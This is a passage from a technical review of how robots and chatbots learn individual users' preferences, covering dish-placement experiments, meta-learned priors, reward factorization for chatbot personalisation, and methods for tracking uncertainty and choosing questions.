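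The training population had 1,000 simulated preferences drawn from four modes, which are clusters of people with similar tastes. Newman and colleagues report 1,000 episodes per training preference in one passage and 100 demonstrations in another. The test set had 100 other preferences with 20 episodes each. The three cupboards had 5, 10 and 25 dishes, and each had as many places as dishes.

The comparison covered four types of network, each in two versions. One version output the matrix of weights, and the other predicted the placement directly. The table shows how often each predicted the right placement before any online update.

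| Network | 5 dishes, direct | 5 dishes, matrix | 10 dishes, direct | 10 dishes, matrix | 25 dishes, direct | 25 dishes, matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow linear | 41.3% | 66.5% | 21.5% | 51.8% | 9.6% | 28.9% |
| Deep linear | 42.5% | 68.0% | 19.9% | 50.4% | 10.1% | 30.3% |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 60.5% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 65.3% | 12.0% | 35.8% |
| Transformer | 72.9% | 77.1% | 60.3% | 67.3% | 16.0% | 41.2% |

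BLR-HAC starts from the transformer with the matrix, which scored 77.1%, 67.3% and 41.2%. The shallow linear model without the matrix scored 41.3%, 21.5% and 9.6%, but it differs in both the network and the matrix. When the linear model also outputs a matrix, the transformer's advantage is between 11 and 16 percentage points. In the largest cupboard, the matrix mattered more than the network, since the shallow linear model with a matrix beat the transformer without one.

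Fewer places are free as the cupboard fills up, so a robot that picks a free place at random is right for 46% of placements with 5 dishes, 29% with 10 and 15% with 25. The linear model without the matrix does worse than this random choice in all three cupboards, so it may not even have learned to avoid full places.

The matrix probably helps so much because the simulated people choose places using the same kind of matrix, which real people may not do. For example, someone who puts the teapot wherever there is room beside the cups has a preference that depends on where the other dishes are, and a fixed weight for each dish and place cannot express it.

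Newman and colleagues call these figures "zero-shot" accuracy, meaning accuracy before any online update. The transformer still gets a history of the test person's behaviour as input, so the robot is not meeting a complete stranger. Accuracy is presumably lower for the first dish, when there is no history. Even with the history, a robot that is right 41.2% of the time leaves the person to move about 15 of 25 dishes.

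### Once the corrections begin

The test with fixed preferences ran for 20 episodes per person. It compared BLR-HAC with a linear model that started from scratch and with a transformer that took five gradient steps on all its parameters between episodes. BLR-HAC and the transformer, both pretrained, started well above the linear model, and their lead was greater in the larger cupboards. BLR-HAC then performed about as well as the transformer. With longer episodes, the linear model did not catch up within the 20 episodes.

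The linear model is probably so slow because it has many weights to learn from few choices. With 25 dishes and 25 places, each dish has 25 weights but comes up only once per episode, so 20 episodes give 20 choices per dish. The person's favourite place is also often full, and then their choice shows only which of the remaining places they like best. A pretrained start already contains a ranking of the places the person has not used yet.

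Newman and colleagues tried step sizes of 1, 5 and 10 for the linear models and used 10. A single correction then changes the difference between the robot's place and the person's place by 20, which should outweigh the start for those two places unless the transformer's weights are very large. Such a large step is sensible only when corrections are always right, as they were in the simulation.

Updating BLR-HAC takes 2 × objects × locations operations, which is 1,250 for the largest cupboard, while updating the transformer takes about 400 million. Newman and colleagues care about the difference because a robot that stops to compute keeps the person waiting. But a laptop does 400 million operations in a fraction of a second, so the difference would matter more with a much larger network or a very cheap chip.

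In another test, the simulated person switched to a different random preference after episode 10. Accuracy fell for every method, but BLR-HAC's fell least in all three cupboards, possibly because the weights nobody had corrected still reflected the population. In the largest cupboard, however, BLR-HAC recovered more slowly than the transformer. Newman and colleagues attribute this to the transformer making better use of the accumulating data.

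All of these results come from simulations in which people corrected every wrong placement immediately and never made a mistake. BLR-HAC also keeps only a single estimate of θ, so after a week the robot can't distinguish a weight the person has confirmed every evening from one the transformer guessed, even though it should give up the guess much more quickly.

### A start designed to be corrected

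The transformer in BLR-HAC is trained to give a start that is accurate immediately, without accounting for the corrections that follow. It could instead be trained to give a start that becomes accurate after a few corrections, even if it is poor at first. Meta-learning takes this approach, using many past tasks to train a model to learn a new one quickly.

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to reward functions with a method called MandRIL. They split the demonstrations for each training task $i$ into two sets. Starting from shared weights $\theta_0$, the method takes a gradient step on one set and measures the loss on the other. It then adjusts $\theta_0$ to reduce that second loss across all tasks:

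$$\min_{\theta_0}\sum_i \mathcal{L}_i^{\text{test}}\big(\theta_0 - \alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{train}}(\theta_0)\big)$$

The loss is the negative log-likelihood from maximum entropy IRL, so a good $\theta_0$ is one from which a small step makes new demonstrations of the same task probable.

Choosing the start that leaves the least squared error after a week of corrections can give quite a different start from averaging. Suppose the right value of some weight is 0 in half of all households and 1 in the other half. A week of corrections removes 80% of the error in the households where it is 0, but only 20% where it is 1, because the relevant dishes rarely come up there. Starting from the average, 0.5, leaves errors of 0.1 and 0.4 after the week. The best start is 0.94, which leaves errors of 0.19 and 0.05. It is close to 1 because the households with that value would take longest to correct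 an error.

Xu and colleagues also explain how this start acts as a prior. For a linear model, a few gradient steps from $\theta_0$ give the most probable weights under a bell-shaped prior centred on $\theta_0$. The width of the prior depends on the size and number of the steps and on the curvature of the loss. The equivalence is exact if the log-likelihood is quadratic, but only rough for the neural networks in their experiments. Losey's update for the robot arm had the same form, with the step size as the variance of the prior, but the researchers picked the starting weights themselves.

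In one experiment, Xu and colleagues tested a meta-learned start on small overhead maps with different types of terrain, one goal object and two obstacles. With only a few demonstrations, the meta-learned start gave much better results than random weights, but learning from scratch caught up by about 20 demonstrations. The meta-learned start also helped with kinds of object that had not appeared in training.

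In the other experiment, an agent in simulated houses had to go to an object or room, or carry an object from one place to another. The table shows success rates after five demonstrations of a new task.

| Start | Carrying, familiar houses | Going, familiar houses | Carrying, new houses | Going, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| Pretraining on the average gradient | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
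| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |
| MandRIL before the demonstrations | 6.0% | 35.3% | 4.3% | 34.6% |

(Xu and colleagues also print overall rates, but those for MandRIL are higher than its rates on the two kinds of task imply, so the separate figures are the safer comparison.)

Pretraining on the average gradient was worse than no pretraining, an effect called negative transfer. It used the same past tasks as MandRIL, so data from other tasks can hurt if the start isn't trained for later learning. MandRIL was nearly useless before the demonstrations. That is acceptable if somebody is willing to give five demonstrations first, but less so in a kitchen, where every early mistake leaves the person another dish to move. BLR-HAC avoids a single compromise start for everyone by making the starting weights depend on the person's own recent behaviour.

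### Borrowing the features

So far the robot has learned its starting weights from other people. It could also learn the features from them. In the cupboard example, someone had to choose colour and reach as features in advance. Such a list is hard to write for a chatbot's replies, where people may care about length, tone, caution and much else.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, learn the list from many users' choices between pairs of replies. In their method, PReF, the reward of user $u$ for a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

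$$r_u(x,y) = \theta_u\cdot\phi(x,y),$$

which is the familiar linear reward, except that a neural network trained on everybody's choices now supplies φ. Each entry of φ is a base reward that all users share, and only the weights $\theta_u$ are personal. The choice model is also familiar. With two options, the Boltzmann formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one reply depends on the difference in reward.

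Learning φ and all the $\theta_u$ together is difficult because many combinations fit equally well. Doubling every feature and halving every weight, for example, leaves all the rewards unchanged. PReF therefore begins with a singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in the table of users' choices, and then maximises the likelihood with a penalty on large weights. For a new user, φ stays fixed, so fitting $\theta_u$ is ordinary logistic regression.

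PReF can also choose its questions. It shows the user the pairs of replies for which the still-plausible weights give the most conflicting predictions, and 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. A cupboard robot can't choose its questions, because the person decides which dish to pick up next.

Shenfeld and colleagues had 28 volunteers make 30 choices each. They used the first 15 to learn each volunteer's weights and the last 15 to compare personalised replies with the default ones from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The volunteers preferred the personalised replies 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The base rewards came entirely from language models playing 84 artificial users with traits such as a liking for long or formal answers, so it is encouraging that they were of any use to real people.

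However, the study compared the adapted replies with unadapted ones, not with replies adapted to what people in general like, so it does not establish that the gain came from fitting each person. If most volunteers preferred shorter answers than GPT-4o gives by default, for example, replies adapted with a single shared reward might have won many of the same comparisons.

### How much of the gain is personal?

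Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separate the two parts. They write each user's weights as a shared term plus a personal deviation,

$$\theta_u = \bar\theta + \delta_u,$$

and compare the accuracy of the full model with its accuracy when every $\delta_u$ is zero. They tested it on two datasets of real people's choices between chatbot replies. One was PRISM, with about 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and the other was a sample of 200 users from Community Alignment, a study in five countries.

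The personal terms $\delta_u$ added nothing measurable in either dataset. On Community Alignment, the model beat a general-purpose reward model by 3 percentage points, but removing every $\delta_u$ changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Eldagla and colleagues then fitted personal terms for 60 people outside the training data, using 5, 10, 25 or 50 of each person's choices. These terms never improved on the shared weights alone. With five choices, they did 1.2 points worse because they fitted noise.

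They also checked that their method could find personal preferences where these existed. On artificial users with strong and conflicting tastes, the user's own weights predicted 91% of choices, while a single shared set of weights predicted 52%. When they planted two opposed groups in the real PRISM data, personal weights reached 88% and shared ones 57%. So the method detects strong differences like these, but it could still miss weaker ones, or preferences that are not a weighted sum of what their frozen language model represents. In many of the original comparisons, one reply may also have been better, so choosing it would reveal little about the person.

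These results are directly relevant to *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a method closely related to PReF. It also learns base rewards from many users and then fits only the weights for a new user, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. The paper reports 71.0% accuracy for new PRISM users with fewer than four examples each, compared with 61.0% for a single shared reward.

Eldagla and colleagues found a fault in the released code for LoRe. It stored the preferred reply as plain text and the rejected one as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could tell which reply was preferred from the punctuation. After they fixed this, accuracy in their runs fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general-purpose reward model. They write that private correspondence with LoRe's creators indicates the fault affected the published accuracies. Until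 someone repeats the original experiments with the repaired code, the 71.0% is not good evidence that a few examples are enough.

Shenfeld and colleagues reported large gains on PRISM as well, but they had to add choices made by a language model simulating the participants, because the original participants had not judged the same replies. Their gains therefore don't contradict the negative result for the real choices.

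*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods, including VRF, which the paper introduces. The table gives accuracies for the most diverse artificial users in PersonalLLM, a dataset in which each user is a mixture of ten existing reward models.

| Method | Users in the training data | New users |
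|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| LoRe | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| PReF | 94.4% | 81.1% |
| VRF | 95.6% | 95.1% |

PReF beat the shared reward by 4 points for people in its training data and lost to it by 9 points for new people. LoRe did slightly worse than the shared reward for both groups, whereas Bose and colleagues had reported it well ahead for similar users. The two studies used different language models, and the fault in the code may also have contributed to the discrepancy.

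VRF avoids the loss by being more careful with newcomers. An encoder, which is a network trained on all users, turns a person's few choices into a bell-shaped distribution that narrows as choices accumulate. The method compares this distribution with K shared patterns of preference and gives pattern $k$ the weight

$$\theta_{u,k} = \frac{\exp(-d_k^2/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(-d_j^2/\tau)},$$

where $d_k$ is the distance from the person's distribution to the pattern and τ controls how sharply the weights favour the nearest one. The newcomer thus gets a blend of patterns found in other people, with no fitting of separate weights to three or four answers. This is much like the first stage of BLR-HAC, where a network also turns recent behaviour into weights in a single pass.

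For real people the advantage is smaller. On PRISM, Lee and colleagues report that VRF predicted 61.6% of newcomers' choices correctly, compared with 60.2% for one shared reward. This result favours personalisation more than Eldagla and colleagues' does, but the gain is only about one extra correct prediction in 70 choices. The large gains so far come mostly from artificial users, whose tastes are strong and consistent and have the same mathematical form as the model. People may have stronger preferences about their own kitchens than about chatbot replies, but none of these studies measured kitchen preferences.

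### A person unlike the training population

Suppose most people keep the cup on the middle shelf, so the trained start gives it a weight of 3 for the middle and 0 for the bottom. One person wants it on the bottom. Under the simple rule, each correction brings the two weights closer by 2α. This person has to correct the cup twice with a step size of 1, and 16 times with a step size of 0.1. If both weights had started at zero, one correction would have been enough with either step size.

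The unusual person has to correct the robot repeatedly on every dish where they differ from the majority, while the typical person doesn't have to make these corrections. A step size of 10 reduces the number to one correction per dish, but then the robot also learns too much from every slip. Setting the width of a Bayesian learner's prior involves the same trade-off. A start that depends on recent behaviour can help somewhat if the training data included people who behaved like the unusual person.

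Taking the features from other people as well can permanently prevent the robot from learning some preferences. Suppose the base rewards learned from many households capture only colour and reach. A person who sorts dishes by which grandmother they came from can correct the robot every evening for a year, and it will only shift weight between colour and reach.

Restrictions on the weights can have a similar effect. LoRe's weights can't be negative, so with one base reward it can't represent somebody who dislikes what the others like. In a test by Eldagla and colleagues with artificial users, LoRe with one base reward predicted 51% of choices, about the same as chance. Their own method, which allows negative weights, predicted 89%. LoRe also reached 89% with two base rewards, since one could be the reverse of the other.

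BLR-HAC is safer in this respect because its matrix has a weight for every dish and every place. The start may be badly wrong about the grandmother's bowl, but corrections can still teach the robot to put it anywhere. Newman and colleagues discuss people whom the training data do not represent, and say that the robot will adapt to them quickly through online corrections. They describe their test data as far from the training distribution, but the accuracies they report are averages over all 100 test preferences. An average can be high even if the few people furthest from the four training clusters would have been better off with a robot that started from zero.

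## How sure can the assistant be of its estimate?

BLR-HAC keeps only a single estimate of each weight and doesn't record how much evidence supports it. This does little harm when the robot is handling a cup. But the robot should move a crystal decanter only if the evidence is strong, and otherwise ask or leave it on the counter. To decide, it needs to track how far the true θ could still be from its estimate.

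Such a record can be the set of all θ that fit the person's choices, a posterior, a bell-shaped approximation to the posterior, or a collection of estimates fitted to resampled data. The posterior is the easiest to follow in a numerical example.

### Bayes' rule with two candidates

A person puts a small blue cup on the bottom shelf, next to the blue plates, although the other small things are on the top shelf. "Sort by colour" explains this better than "sort by size". Suppose a colour-sorter would put the cup there 80% of the time and a size-sorter 20% of the time, so the placement is four times as likely under the first explanation. Bayes' rule turns this comparison into a probability for each candidate θ:

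$$P(\theta\mid D) = \frac{P(D\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(D\mid\theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

Here $D$ is the list of choices so far, $P(\theta)$ is the prior, and $P(D\mid\theta)$ comes from the choice model. With two candidates, the arithmetic is simpler in odds, because each placement like this one multiplies the odds for colour by 4. Three such placements raise even odds to 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

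| Telling placements | Colour, from even odds | Colour, from a prior of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 80% | 17% |
| 2 | 94% | 46% |
| 3 | 98% | 77% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 93% |

The last column assumes that only 5% of households sort by colour. The same three placements then give 77%, which is right as long as the 5% is. A robot whose starting point was trained on other people has a prior like this built in, even if nobody has written it down as a probability. A placement that is equally likely under both explanations, such as a large blue plate at the bottom, does not change the odds.

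Suppose the three cups came out of the dishwasher in one stack, and the person set them down together. That was one decision, so starting from even odds, the robot should be 80% sure. It got 98% because it multiplied three likelihoods, which is correct only if the choices are independent once θ is fixed. Choices within an evening often aren't independent, because the person may be in a hurry or may have decided at the start to keep the top shelf clear for a cake.

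### Every θ that still fits

If the person never made mistakes, the robot could do without probabilities. Each choice would show that the chosen option was at least as good as every alternative,

$$\theta\cdot\big(\phi(s,a^*)-\phi(s,a')\big)\ge 0,$$

and the robot would keep every θ that satisfies all these inequalities. The blue bowl on the bottom shelf, for example, rules out every θ that values reach more than colour. The true θ always stays in the set, and the robot needs neither a prior nor a value for β. Amin and colleagues use the ellipsoid algorithm to shrink a set of this kind after each mistake.

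A single slip makes the method rule out the true θ. The person with θ = (2, 1) and β = 3 puts the bowl on the best shelf 95% of the time, so the chance of at least one slip in 20 such choices is 64%. If the person slips by putting the bowl on the middle shelf, the only θ left are those that give colour and reach exactly equal weight.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct a set that allows for slips. It contains every θ close enough to the current estimate $\hat\theta$:

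$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H\,(\theta-\hat\theta)\le b^2$$

The matrix $H$ adds up the information from all demonstrations so far, where information measures how strongly the person's behaviour would respond to a change in each weight. If $b$ is 1 and the robot has 16 units of information about colour but only 1 about reach, the set extends 0.25 on either side of the estimate for colour and 1 on either side for reach. The designer picks a probability in advance, such as 95%, and the true θ lies inside the set with at least that probability.

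The guarantee requires the robot to know β and to first gather a minimum of information about every part of θ that the available environments can reveal. This minimum depends on the true θ, so the robot can't check whether it has gathered enough. Villin and colleagues derive a cautious limit on how long this takes, but in their experiments they treat the first third of the demonstrations as a warm-up.

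### Computing a posterior

The posterior over two candidate rewards can be calculated by hand, but the number of candidates grows quickly with the number of weights. With 20 possible values for each weight, two weights give 400 candidates and six give 64 million. Ramachandran and Amir therefore used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the possible rewards that spends more time where the posterior is higher. The rewards it visits serve as a sample from the posterior. However, at each step the algorithm has to solve the whole planning problem again to work out how the person would behave under a new reward.

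Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by working backwards. Their method, QVIRL, learns a joint bell-shaped distribution over the Q-values of all actions. These give the probabilities of the person's choices directly, and they give the reward by subtraction:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,E\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$$

If an action has a Q-value of 10, the next state has a value of 9 and γ is 0.9, the reward is 10 − 0.9 × 9 = 1.9. Computing Q-values from rewards would require planning. However, the distribution is approximate, because the largest of several quantities with bell-shaped distributions doesn't have a bell-shaped distribution itself.

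The paper tests the approximation by checking its calibration. A method is calibrated if its 90% intervals contain the truth about 90% of the time. On 100 random 8 × 8 grids, a simulated expert gave five demonstrations of five steps each. QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90.1% of states, compared with 88.8% for ValueWalk, a slow MCMC method used as the reference, and 52.1% for AVRIL, an older fast method. AVRIL keeps a single estimate of the Q-values, so it leaves out much of the uncertainty about which behaviour is best.

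These are good results for QVIRL, but the test conditions were favorable. The learner was given the same β that had generated the demonstrations, and a prior with the same mean and spread as the distribution the rewards were drawn from. Under those conditions, an exact posterior is calibrated on average by construction. The test therefore shows that QVIRL's approximations do little harm, but not how accurate its intervals would be with a real person. QVIRL also learned to play the video game Pong from the raw screen, scoring 19.7, compared with 20.0 for a strong method that doesn't produce a reward posterior. There was no reference posterior to compare QVIRL's with on a problem of that size.

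### A bell curve that follows the corrections

A robot arm in someone's hands can't wait for a neural network to train. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, keep a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution over θ and update it after each correction. They use a Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. The update looks like the simple rule with a matrix $K$ in place of the step size:

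$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + K\big(\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

$$K = (P+M)J^\top\big[J(P+M)J^\top+N\big]^{-1},\qquad P_{\text{new}} = (I-KJ)(P+M)$$

The covariance matrix $P$ records how uncertain each weight is and how the errors in different weights are correlated. $N$ is the noise in the person's corrections. $J$ measures how much the best trajectory's features change when θ changes, and $M$ allows for small shifts in the preference between corrections.

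Suppose a robot arm is carrying coffee, and its estimate of the person's preferences has a low variance of 0.01 for the weight on a laptop in its way and a high variance of 1 for the weight on the table. Let $N$ and $J$ be 1 for each weight and $M$ be 0. A correction that changes both features by 1 then moves the table weight by 0.5 and the laptop weight by only 0.01. The variance for the table falls to 0.5, so the next two steps are 1/3 and 1/4. Each weight gets its own shrinking step size, which suits a stationary preference. If $M$ were 0.1, the step would level off at about 0.27 and the robot would never stop adjusting.

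The record is small for a few features. Two weights need two variances and one covariance, but the 625 weights of BLR-HAC's largest cupboard would need 195,625 numbers. A more serious drawback is that $P_{\text{new}}$ doesn't depend on what the person does in the correction. This lets the robot calculate it beforehand, which helps with planning, but it also means that a correction that contradicts the estimate makes the robot as much surer as one that confirms it. Bayes' rule with two candidates instead makes the robot less sure after a contrary placement, taking the odds from 16 to 1 back to 4 to 1.

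Losey and O'Malley tested the filter in simulation, with a robot arm that carried coffee near a laptop and a table. They used 48 environments, which differed in the starting point and the positions of the two obstacles. The true weights were +1 and −1, and the robot's initial estimates were 0 for both, or 0.9 and 0 in a second test. The simulated person corrected only the point of the path furthest from what they wanted, which gives biased corrections instead of the evenly scattered ones the filter assumes.

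One robot used the simple rule, with a step size equal to the filter's average step. A second used the filter, and a third used the filter and also picked the environment in which the next correction would reduce $P$ most. The first two robots ran 100 times each, and the filter gave smaller errors in θ and smaller shortfalls than the simple rule. Since the average step was the same, the filter probably did better because it divided the step better between the weights. Picking environments helped most in the second test, where one weight was already nearly right and the robot could concentrate on the other. But the tests used only two weights, and the third robot ran only once because its choices involved no chance.

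### Resampling whole evenings

Bootstrap resampling estimates uncertainty without a formula for the posterior. If the robot has records of five evenings, it draws five at random, allowing repeats, and fits θ to the draw. Repeating this a hundred times gives a hundred estimates, called an ensemble, and the robot can treat their spread as its uncertainty.

The robot should draw whole evenings instead of single placements. Suppose each of the five evenings contains three telling placements. On four evenings all three favour colour, and on the fifth all three favour size, because the person made one decision each evening. If the robot draws 15 single placements with replacement, size wins a majority in 0.4% of the draws. If it draws five whole evenings with replacement, size wins in 5.8%. The second figure better reflects the robot's uncertainty, because the robot has seen only five decisions.

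A hundred sets of weights take a hundred times as much computation as one. That is still very little for a linear model, but it would be a lot for a large transformer. The robot doesn't have to store corrections from old evenings, because each member of the ensemble can apply a new evening's corrections a random number of times, averaging one, which is nearly equivalent to resampling.

After the first evening, though, every draw consists of that evening alone, so all hundred estimates agree when the robot knows least. For the estimates to disagree this early, they must start from different weights, drawn from a prior. They also share the same features and choice model, so their agreement is no evidence that the features or the model are right.

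Ensembles are common for the reward models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's judgments. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that a standard reward model gives each reply a single number and no indication of uncertainty. Instead of using an ensemble, the paper computes a Gaussian posterior for only the last layer of the network. That layer is a weighted sum of features, so this amounts to tracking θ with φ held fixed, and it takes one pass through the network instead of an ensemble's many. The paper also warns that either method's uncertainty estimate helps only if it follows the real uncertainty. Standard training data make this harder because they record a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same answer.

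### Act, ask or hold back

Suppose the robot is holding a small blue cup. Putting it in the right place is worth 10 to the person, and putting it in the wrong place is worth 0. Leaving it on the counter is worth 6, because the person then has to put it away but doesn't have to hunt for it. The table uses probabilities from the earlier example.

| Probability of colour | Expected reward, with the blue dishes | Expected reward, counter | Gain from a truthful answer |
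|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 77% | 7.7 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| 98% | 9.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |

The last column is 10, which the robot gets if it knows the answer, minus the best it can expect without asking. If a question causes the person 1 point of annoyance, the robot should ask at 50% and 77% and act without asking at 98%. If nobody is there to ask, it should use the counter at 50% and the blue dishes at 77%.

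For a linear reward, the average of θ · φ over θ equals the average θ times φ, so a robot that only maximises expected reward can plan with the mean and ignore the spread. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, choose the final settings of an assistive robot in a similar way, by maximising the average reward under their posterior, but their reward is nonlinear and they also average over what the settings might do to the user's body. The spread still matters for deciding whether to ask, and for a robot designed to avoid bad outcomes even if that lowers the average reward.

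A robot that guards against the worst plausible θ leaves the cup on the counter in all three rows of the table, because the counter guarantees 6 and the shelf might give 0. At 98% this is overcautious. A milder criterion is the average over the worst 10% of cases. At 98%, the shelf gives 0 in a fifth of those cases and 10 in the rest, so it averages 8 and the robot moves the cup there. At 77%, the shelf gives 0 in all of them, so the robot leaves the cup on the counter.

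Losey and O'Malley plan for the worst case over a small set of θ, made up of the current estimate and points one standard deviation away from it, which gives five candidates when there are two weights. An arm with a confident estimate for the laptop but not for the table then keeps away from the table. Searching for the path with the best worst case is slow, so they instead find the best path for each candidate and follow whichever of these paths earns the least reward under its own candidate. This shortcut can lose the intended caution. The best place for the cup is with the blue dishes if the person sorts by colour, and with the small dishes if the person sorts by size. The counter is best in neither case, so the robot would never put the cup there.

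How much caution lowers the average score depends on the quality of the posterior. Bajgar and colleagues compared policies that maximise the average with policies that maximise the worst 10%, in the same 100 grids as before. They scored a random policy as 0 and the best policy under the true reward as 100. The averages in the table can exceed 100 because they cover all the rewards that are possible under the reference posterior.

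| Method | Policy aims at | Average over the reference posterior | Worst 10% | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | Average | 112.1 | 59.9 | 75.4 |
| ValueWalk | Worst 10% | 107.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL | Average | 106.4 | 49.0 | 70.8 |
| QVIRL | Worst 10% | 89.6 | 49.7 | 66.9 |
| AVRIL | Average | 5.4 | −86.3 | −22.2 |
| AVRIL | Worst 10% | 27.1 | 14.0 | 36.7 |

With ValueWalk, caution lowered average performance by 4 points and raised worst-case performance by 2. With QVIRL, it lowered the average by 17 points and raised the worst case by less than 1, a gain within the margin of error. Bajgar and colleagues suspect that QVIRL describes the middle of the posterior better than its tails, which a cautious policy relies on. So good calibration at the 90% level was not enough to make caution worthwhile. AVRIL benefited the most from caution but still performed far worse than the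 others.

### Choosing the question

A good question is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give easily. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, express this as information gain, for a question $q$ with answer $y$:

$$I(q) = \mathcal{H}(y\mid q) - E_\theta\big[\mathcal{H}(y\mid q,\theta)\big]$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures unpredictability in bits. For example, a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew θ.

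At even odds between colour and size, the robot considers both answers about the small blue cup equally likely, so the first term is 1. If the person follows either rule 80% of the time, their answers have an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the question is expected to provide 0.28 bits of information. After one, two and three answers in favour of colour, the expected information from a similar question falls to 0.18, 0.07 and 0.02 bits. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the robot should stop as soon as no remaining question is expected to provide more information than the penalty for asking it. With a penalty of 0.05 bits per question, the robot stops after the third answer.

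An older rule, volume removal, mainly selects questions whose answers the robot can't predict. Bıyık and colleagues show that a choice between two identical options gets the highest possible score under this rule, even though the robot learns nothing from the answer. Information gain gives that question a score of 0, because knowing θ wouldn't make the answer any more predictable.

The paper also recommends starting with demonstrations. The robot uses them to form its first posterior, then asks which of two trajectories the person prefers. This order gives at least as much information as the reverse, because demonstrations are equally informative whenever they come, but the robot can choose better questions after seeing them. In simulations, one demonstration and 10 questions worked as well as 30 questions alone for a driving task, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for a robot arm. (The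 paper also says each run had 25 questions, so the source of the 30 and 35 is unclear.) For the arm, three demonstrations were worse than one. The arm is hard to steer well, so poor demonstrations concentrated the posterior in the wrong place, and the robot then needed questions to correct this.

Fifteen people tried the approach, using the older rule, on a real robot arm. They preferred giving one demonstration and answering 15 questions to giving five demonstrations without questions, and thought the robot did the task better afterwards. They did not find the training significantly easier, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question. In a separate comparison, with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on the real arm, participants found the questions chosen by information gain easier to answer.

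More information about θ doesn't always help the robot choose. Suppose one shelf is worth either 5 or 7 to the person and the other is worth 1. The robot doesn't know θ exactly, but it already knows where to put the dish, so a question would only waste the person's time. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) therefore offers two rules. The first seeks information about the reward, and the second seeks information about where the robot's policy may fall short. In 10 × 10 grids with only two starting points, the second rule, weighted by how often the robot would visit each state, led to smaller shortfalls. In 8 × 8 grids where the robot could start anywhere, the two rules did about equally well.

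The paper also shows how a seemingly sensible rule for choosing demonstrations can fail. One earlier method requests demonstrations from states where the expert's next action is hardest to predict. In a grid with a "jail" that no action can leave, every action in the jail is equally good, so the expert acts at random there. The method selected the jail every time, which yielded no useful information, while both new rules found the best policy within 10 demonstrations.

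For the second rule, Bajgar and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many demonstrations the robot needs, on average, before its policy is probably close to the best. They describe this as the first such guarantee for active IRL with an expert who makes mistakes. For a task with 100 states, five actions, a discount factor of 0.9, β = 4 and both tolerances at 0.1, the limit is about 9 trillion demonstrations. In the 10 × 10 grids, the weighted rule reached those tolerances within 50 questions. The proof is useful because it rules out the robot getting stuck for ever, but it is little help in estimating how long a person would have to keep answering questions.

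Villin and colleagues have the robot choose the environment for each demonstration. In simulations with 100 mazes that shared the same three goals, choosing the most informative maze each time did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in rotation did after 100. The guarantee didn't cover this version because it skipped the warm-up, and the version with a warm-up caught up only after about 60 demonstrations. The robot often picked mazes with no route to any goal, where the expert's random wandering revealed that the other squares were all worth the same. Choosing made no difference when every environment gave the same information. A household robot can't change the kitchen's layout, but it can choose what to ask, for example by holding up a dish that is both small and blue and asking where it goes.

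### Sure and wrong

All these measures of uncertainty depend on a choice model. If the model is wrong, more data can make the posterior narrower without bringing it closer to the truth.

The mildest error is a wrong β. Suppose the robot assumes that people follow their rule 80% of the time, but this person does so 60% of the time. Six of ten informative placements point to colour and four to size. The robot multiplies its odds for colour by 4 six times and divides them by 4 four times, which gives 16 to 1, or 94%. With the right β, each placement changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, and the probability is 69%. The robot still favours the right rule, but it will stop asking too soon.

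Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL with wrong values of β on simulated experts ranging from random to nearly perfect, and measured how much probability the learner gave to the best action. Assuming the expert was more careless than it really was did less harm than assuming it was more careful, and with few demonstrations it worked better than using the true β. They leave learning β along with the reward to future work. Park and Collins already do this for choices between pairs of outcomes, using a prior on β and a Gaussian approximation to the joint posterior, but so far they have tested it only on 30 simulated users. Villin and colleagues prove that their guarantee still holds when β is wrong, but with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the behaviour the model assumes.

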